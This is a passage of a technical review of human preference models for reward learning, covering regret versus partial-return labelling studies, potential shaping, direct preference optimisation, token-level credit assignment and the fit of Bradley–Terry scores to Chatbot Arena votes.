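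The partial-return model depended heavily on the second round of data. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, it scored −12.7 when trained on the first round alone, while the regret model scored 0.999. Each model got the same score when the researchers instead removed only the pairs in which a segment ended early. Without those pairs, the data did not determine the constant that can be added to every reward, so the partial-return model failed on human data in the way their theorem describes.

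The researchers also tested the learned reward functions on 100 other maps with the same rewards. The regret model did better at some dataset sizes and about as well at others, but none of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.2). The human data therefore support the regret model more strongly as a description of choices than as a way to learn rewards that carry over to new maps.

### Influencing how people choose

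Four of the same researchers later asked whether people could learn to follow a particular preference model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three methods, mostly in the delivery game. Each experiment compared a control group with one group steered towards partial return and another towards regret.

In the first experiment, people compared segments while the screen showed either the partial return or the regret of each one. Nobody told them to use these numbers.

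In the second experiment, people learned to calculate a number for each segment. One group learned the "score so far", which is the partial return, and the other learned the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the value of the last state. Because both segments in a pair started on the same square, choosing the higher final score was the same as choosing the lower regret. People practised with feedback and were warned not to judge by the other number. A variant of this experiment trained people in the delivery game and then collected their preferences in a new game about a spaceship.

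The third experiment changed only the question shown to labellers. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often a noiseless version of each model matched people's answers, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

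| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43, plus a second round | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

The increases for partial return were significant in all four rows, and those for regret in the first two. In every control group, regret matched people's answers better than partial return did. The last three rows repeat the original finding with new people, recruited through the website Prolific, and mostly random segments. The first row probably doesn't count as a repetition. Its control group provided 1,793 preferences under the same procedure as the 1,812 in the original study, so the two datasets may largely overlap.

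Each method has a drawback. Showing people the numbers requires already knowing the reward function, so there is no need to learn it. Training roughly doubled the length of the study and raised the payment per person from $3.75 to $7.50. In the spaceship game, people trained to follow regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained to follow partial return, and rated themselves worse at working out the number they had learned. The researchers suspect fatigue, although the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. Changing the question takes almost no extra time or money, but its effect was small.

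A further experiment tried two new questions on labellers in a version of the delivery game where tunnels send the van to a random place. In this version, regret differs from the change in expected return, which also counts luck. With ten people per group, neither question moved preferences significantly towards its intended model. The question meant to favour the change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead moved them significantly towards regret.

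### Which model to train people towards

If people can learn to follow either model, a designer can choose what information their answers will contain. People trained to judge by partial return would reveal the potential, which helps if someone later uses the reward with a different discount factor. But their answers would not necessarily reveal which policy is best. In the training experiment, the partial-return group followed its model closely, yet the reward functions learned from its answers performed worse than those learned from the control group's answers. The data contained too few of the pairs that determine the constant, and the results improved once the researchers added 50 such pairs, labelled using the true reward.

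People also have to be able to separate what happened in a segment from what they expect to happen next. In the delivery game they had learned the reward for every move, but most real tasks don't come with a stated reward for each step. For a chess player who cares only about winning, a clip in which White captures Black's queen has the same partial return as a clip in which nothing happens. A player who answered strictly by partial return would have to rate nearly all clips of unfinished games as equal.

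When labellers are trained to judge by regret, their answers don't reveal the potential, but they do show directly which decisions are good. In the training experiment, this led to near-optimal policies more often, without any additional pairs. People also found regret more natural than partial return. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with the rule they had learned averaged 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

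A designer could also collect both kinds of answers, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests, to learn about outcomes as well as decisions. The learner would need each answer labelled with its question, because the same choice means something different under each preference model.

It is less clear that people in the training experiment were still expressing preferences, because the researchers asked them which path had the highest score of the kind they had learned about, not which path they preferred. The experiment shows that people can do the calculation for a reward function they have memorised, but not that they could apply the same rule to their own values.

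### Rival explanations

Endpoint values may affect people's preferences because people have some expectation of what will happen next, rather than because they compare a segment with optimal play. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward functions learned in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments seemed to include anticipated rewards, which suggests that those labellers were also looking ahead.

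Their own model, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also uses, gives no weight to the start state. If people estimated future reward accurately, its weights in the delivery game would be 0, 1 and 1. The fitted weight of −0.53 on the start state is about halfway between this model and the regret model.

Marklund and Van Roy's method, which learns the reward and people's expectations separately, can still reproduce the fitted scores. It would fit them exactly with

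R̂(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + 0.53[V⋆(s′) − V⋆(s)]

and an estimate of future reward equal to 0.41V⋆. Adding these up over a segment gives weights of −0.53, 1 and 0.94. The learned reward is then the true reward plus potential shaping, so it has the right optimal policies but the wrong potential. Marklund and Van Roy tested the method only on simulated choices.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge actions by what they believe the agent can do. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a person who expects the car to make mistakes may prefer the long one. Their model replaces the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy that the person imagines. In a human study, priming people's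 beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

This is evidence against a regret model in which everyone assumes optimal play, but we still can't recover the potential from people's preferences. This is because shaping also doesn't change the advantage under an imagined policy, as long as the person imagines the same policy before and after shaping.

Dandekar and colleagues also argue that assuming optimal play isn't always the best way to label. If the trained agent will still make mistakes, a labeller who approves of the cliff road may teach it to take that road and drive off the edge. Judging by optimal play is right when noiseless preferences are unlimited and the agent can represent any policy, but when data is limited or the agent is weaker, labels based on a realistic view of its abilities can lead to better results.

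### How far the results extend

Most of this evidence comes from short segments on small grids. A person can see the whole map and the destination at once, so guessing the value of a square is much easier than guessing what a robot could achieve from an unfamiliar position. The instructions may also have encouraged people to look ahead, because they presented the van's total earnings as the goal. People who judge a clip without a stated goal might pay more attention to what happens in it.

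The studies also selected for careful subjects. Knox and colleagues excluded about two-thirds of the people who took part. The later study excluded 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment that changed the question. The training experiment excluded 1 of 11 people in the regret group but 9 of 19 in each of the others, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. Its significance tests compared about 500 answers per group, but each group had only ten people. Answers from the same person are likely to resemble each other, which makes the evidence weaker than the p-values suggest.

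Later work, including *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and *SP3O*, already relies on the original result. But Knox is an author of all three human studies described here, so a replication by an independent group would be valuable.

None of the three studies tested the effect of shaping directly. Researchers could test it by teaching two groups the same game with reward functions that differ only by a potential-based shaping term, then showing both groups the same segments. The groups should disagree about segments with different endpoints if people judge by partial return, and give the same answers if people judge by regret.

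## Comparisons of language-model answers

Preference data is best known for its use in training language models, where labellers usually compare two complete answers to the same prompt. For these comparisons, potential shaping preserves both the optimal policy and the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other.

### Tokens as actions

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text. A special token ends the answer and leads to a terminal state. Rewards are usually undiscounted.

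Shaping changes the total score of an answer to prompt x by Φ(end) − Φ(x), which is −Φ(x) because the potential is zero at the end. This change is the same for every answer to x, so preferences between them don't change. The same is true of any complete trajectories that share a start state.

As with complete trajectories, if two token reward functions give the same choice probabilities for every pair of answers to x, they differ only by potential shaping. The change in total score is the same for every answer to x. The potential of an unfinished answer is the sum of the changes in reward for its tokens so far, minus this change in total score.

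Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore determine each answer's total score up to one constant per prompt, but not how that score is divided among tokens. The only restriction on the division is that answers that begin with the same words must have the same rewards for those words, because a token's reward cannot depend on the text after it.

A Boltzmann-rational writer's choices also identify the token rewards up to potential shaping, because S′-redistribution can't occur when each token leads to only one next state.

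Comparing answers of different lengths also removes the opposite mismatch, in which adding a constant to every reward changes the best policy without changing trajectory preferences. For example, adding 0.1 to the reward for every token favours long answers, because it adds 10 points to a 100-token answer and only 5 to a 50-token one. This difference affects which of the two answers is preferred.

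### A three-token example

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model can reply "It's Canberra" or "It's Sydney". Each answer has three tokens: "It's", the city and the end token. The total scores are 2 for Canberra and −1 for Sydney, so at β = 1 a person prefers the first answer 95 per cent of the time.

The table shows four sets of token rewards that fit this preference. The last two columns give the probability of preferring Canberra when the answers are complete and when they stop just before the end token.

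| Token rewards | "It's" | "Canberra" | End | "Sydney" | End | Complete | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 95% | 50% |
| All on the city | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Uneven | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 95% | 12% |
| Optimal advantages | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

Setting the potential to 1 after "It's", −1 after "It's Canberra" and 1 after "It's Sydney" turns the top row into the uneven one. The optimal advantages add up to 0 and −3. Both are 2 lower than the original totals, and this difference is the free constant for the prompt.

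### Direct preference optimisation

The free constant makes it possible to train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method that does this, known as DPO. They treat a whole answer y as a single action with score r(x, y). The aim is a policy that scores well but stays close to a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model before this stage of training. The objective is therefore the expected score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. (The paper writes β for λ, which is not the inverse temperature.) The best policy is

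π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = λ ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ ln Z(x)

Z(x) would take a lot of computation to calculate, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two answers to x. DPO can therefore use the log-ratio of the two policies as the score and train the policy by supervised learning to reproduce people's choices.

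Rafailov and colleagues call two score functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They proved that equivalent functions give the same preferences and the same best policy, and that one member of each class can be written as λ ln(π/π_ref). In the Canberra example, suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time and λ = 1. Then ln Z is 1.36, and subtracting it from the original scores of 2 and −1 gives DPO's scores of 0.64 and −2.36. The difference is still 3, and the trained model answers "Canberra" 95 per cent of the time.

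The 2024 paper extends this equivalence from whole answers to tokens, where it becomes potential shaping. For each token, Rafailov and colleagues derive

λ ln[π⋆(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V⋆(s′) − V⋆(s)

Here V⋆ includes the penalty for departing from the reference model. The right-hand side is the reward shaped with V⋆, so DPO's token scores are optimal advantages for the penalised objective. Over a complete answer they add up to the total reward minus V⋆(x), and V⋆(x) cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The paper concludes that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward if the two answers being compared start in the same state and both end in a terminal state.

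In the Canberra example, DPO gives 0.64 to "Canberra", −2.36 to "Sydney" and 0 to the other tokens. It would give the same numbers whichever row of the table described the person's actual reward, so this particular division of the score comes from the method rather than from the comparisons.

In one example, Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two mistakes: a salary offer of 250k instead of 38k, and a management position instead of an entry-level one. Both mistakes stood out in the token scores of a model trained with DPO. This suggests that the model had learned which words make a summary worse, although it was given only judgements of whole summaries. The example doesn't show that labellers attach their reward to those words rather than to the finished text.

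The pattern of scores across tokens also varies. In a pair of answers shown in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO's scores were nearly uniform across tokens, although several wrong tokens scored lower. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the scores during training and found that the 20% of tokens with the largest scores at earlier stages had only limited overlap with the top 20% at the end.

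### Rules for dividing a score among tokens

Reinforcement learning on language models often gives every token in an answer the same credit, which makes it hard to learn which tokens helped. Recent methods divide the credit more finely. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine how to divide it, so each method needs another rule or source of information.

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes an earlier method, RED, which rewards each token by how much it raises the reward model's score for the text so far. If the rewards exactly equal these changes in score, they add up to the score of the whole answer minus that of the bare prompt. RED is then potential shaping, and it preserves the optimal policy even if the scores for unfinished answers are inaccurate.

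*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward for each sentence among its tokens, using weights that add up to 1. The total reward stays the same, so in principle the division doesn't change which answers are best. In practice, this argument doesn't apply exactly, because the method uses the weights to scale the training signal and clips the result for stability.

Another approach uses information that the comparisons lack. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) covers rewards from automatic checkers, such as a program that tests a database query. The method computes the model's token probabilities with and without the information the checker uses, such as a reference answer, and gives more credit to the tokens whose probabilities change most. In one example, a query reads a table named "telefone", which doesn't exist, while the reference query uses "phone".

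A poor division of the reward among tokens does more harm when a system acts directly on the scores of unfinished answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, study systems that leave the language model unchanged but steer it as it writes, favouring tokens that lead a reward model to give the text so far a high score. They proved that a reward model fitted only to complete answers may assign any score to an unfinished one. In the Canberra table, the token rewards in the top row give the system no guidance until the last token, when it has already named a city, while the uneven rewards steer it towards Sydney.

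To fix this, they also train the reward model on the beginnings of answers, assuming that the first i tokens of the preferred answer beat the first i tokens of the other. With unlimited data, the scores then predict which of two beginnings is more likely to lead to the preferred answer. The scores are forecasts based on how answers in the dataset continue, rather than sums of the reward so far. In experiments on three text-generation datasets, this method worked better than earlier steering methods and about as well as DPO.

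*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores an unfinished answer by its best possible completion. In the Canberra example, "It's" then scores 2, no matter how often answers in the dataset continue with "Sydney". Under the rule of Rashid and colleagues, a beginning scores lower if it often leads to bad answers. The two rules can therefore produce different potentials from the same comparisons of complete answers.

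### When shaping affects preferences again

Shaping cancels only because the two answers share a prompt and are both finished. In other comparisons, some of the potentials at the start and end of the two stretches of text remain. The table shows which ones remain without discounting, where one stretch runs from state s to s′ and the other from u to u′.

| Comparison | Remaining terms |
|---|---|
| Complete answers to the same prompt | None |
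| Unfinished answers to the same prompt | Φ(s′) − Φ(u′) |
| Alternative next steps in the same chain of reasoning | Φ(s′) − Φ(u′) |
| Complete answers to different prompts | Φ(u) − Φ(s) |
| Unfinished stretches of dialogue with different histories | All four |

When labellers compare reasoning steps, the result depends on whether they judge reward or progress. Suppose a model has to solve 3x + 6 = 21 and earns a reward only for the final answer. One possible next step divides both sides by 3, and another restates the equation. Neither step earns a reward, so a labeller who followed the partial-return model would be indifferent. Most people would probably prefer the division because it makes progress. A learner that assumes partial return will then treat this progress as reward, as it does with robots and delivery vans.

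With 1,000 prompts, there are 1,000 free constants, one for each prompt. Comparisons between answers to different prompts determine how these constants differ. It takes at least 999 such comparisons to link all the prompts and leave only one constant undetermined.

A model that must answer whatever prompt it receives doesn't need comparisons between answers to different prompts. An engineer who filters answers to many prompts with a single cut-off score does need them, because otherwise a good answer to one prompt may score lower than a bad answer to another. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) mention that earlier work normalised the average score for each prompt to zero. This fixes the constant for each prompt, but it assumes that the answers to every prompt are equally good on average.

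### Chatbot scores as advantages

A conversation with a chatbot usually continues after a reply. If the conversation is the task, the state after the reply isn't terminal, and the reply's reward is only part of the return. Knox and colleagues examine what reward models learn in this setting, where each reply is one action and the user's next message leads to the next state.

Knox and colleagues describe the standard approach, used for ChatGPT and Sparrow among others, as fitting a reward function to comparisons of single replies and then training the chatbot as if the conversation ended after each reply. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. They object that developers give no reason for this choice, although an agent in a task with many steps should normally add up its rewards. The comparisons can't justify the choice either, because they cover only one step and so contain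 no information about γ.

The choice makes more sense if labellers judge replies by regret. The fitted score is then the optimal advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot should choose the reply with the highest score. This changes how the score is interpreted but not how the chatbot is trained.

Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. Guessing the meaning gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while asking for clarification gives 0 now but leads to an answer worth 3. Without discounting, the advantages are −2 for guessing and 0 for asking. At β = 1, labellers who judge only the immediate reward prefer the guess 73 per cent of the time, and a chatbot trained on their preferences with γ = 0 will guess. Labellers who judge by regret prefer the clarifying question 88 per cent of the time, and the same training procedure produces a chatbot that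 asks.

With exact advantages, the best reply to every message scores zero, so the same replies are best whatever the value of γ. But comparisons between replies to the same message determine their scores only up to a constant, which may differ from message to message. Suppose the constant is 5 for the message that follows a guess and 0 for the one that follows a clarifying question. A chatbot that adds its scores over both turns then gets −2 + 5 = 3 for guessing and 0 for asking, so it guesses. With γ = 0, it ignores later turns and compares only replies to the same message, so the constants cancel. Setting γ = 0 is therefore a useful precaution when the scores are advantages, although it is a mistake when they are rewards.

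Knox and colleagues offer this as a more consistent interpretation of existing practice, not as an experimental finding about chatbot labellers. Their evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery game. Comparisons of replies that end a conversation can't show whether labellers judge by regret or by partial return, because both models predict the same choices there. A test would need replies with different consequences for later turns, like the guess and the clarifying question.

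Knox and colleagues' account also concerns whole replies, whereas DPO's advantages concern individual tokens. They treat writing a reply token by token as a separate problem, because the user doesn't respond until the reply is finished. They take no position on whether reinforcement learning is the right way to solve it.

### Whether one score fits the data

All of these results assume that a single score per answer explains people's choices. This is hard to check with typical datasets. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used MultiPref for its experiments, which contains 10,461 answers to 5,323 prompts, or just under two per prompt. Preferences between two answers can't form a cycle, and some difference in score will fit any split of the votes between them.

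Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between answers connected by a chain of comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. A neural network will still score both, but the difference between the scores depends on how the network generalises.

Even within a prompt, the size of the reward difference between two answers is uncertain. Large datasets usually contain each comparison only once, so the observed choice frequency is 0 or 100 per cent, and the best-fitting difference is infinite. In practice, reward models give finite differences because they generalise across similar answers. Measures of preference strength can add information that single choices lack, but good measures are hard to find. When Kaufmann and colleagues measured strength by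 the agreement among MultiPref's four annotators, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 3 percentage points. With the annotators' own ratings of strength, it rose by only 0.6 points, which was not significant, and response times didn't help.

Pukdee and colleagues tested how much the links between comparisons affect a reward model's accuracy. They fitted reward models to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate, at 82 per cent. The model trained on SHP reached 78 per cent, and those trained on two safety-focused datasets reached 74 and 75 per cent. By the paper's measure, SHP's comparisons were also much better connected to the test data than those in the safety datasets, although SHP's score differences were smaller.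 Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of other differences between them. The test also can't show whether a single score fits human choices, because another reward model supplied the test labels.

When no single score per answer can reproduce the preferences, more data doesn't remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences over 16 items. One followed the Bradley–Terry model and the other violated it, but both had the same best-fitting scores. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to their targets in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the set that violated it.

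The error can change which answer ranks highest. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three options, where people prefer A to B and A to C by small margins but B to C by a large one. If A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 88 per cent of the time, and each pair is equally common in the data, then B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons and A wins only 60 per cent. The fitted model therefore ranks B above A, although most people prefer A to either alternative.

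The same paper looks for such misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. It analyses 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, after excluding ties and then any pair with fewer than 100 votes left. The part of the log-odds that fails the cycle test made up 4.2 per cent of the total squared log-odds, against an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where one score per model was correct (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, since after a correction for noise, using one score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit.

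This test scores models rather than individual answers, and it pools votes from many people and prompts. Pooling can create a cycle even if a single score per answer fits the votes on each prompt. For instance, people might rank three models A > B > C on coding, B > C > A on writing and C > A > B on mathematics. If each kind of prompt is equally common and people always choose the higher-ranked model, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The Chatbot Arena result is therefore evidence against giving each model one overall score, but it does not show whether a single score per answer fits the votes on a given prompt.
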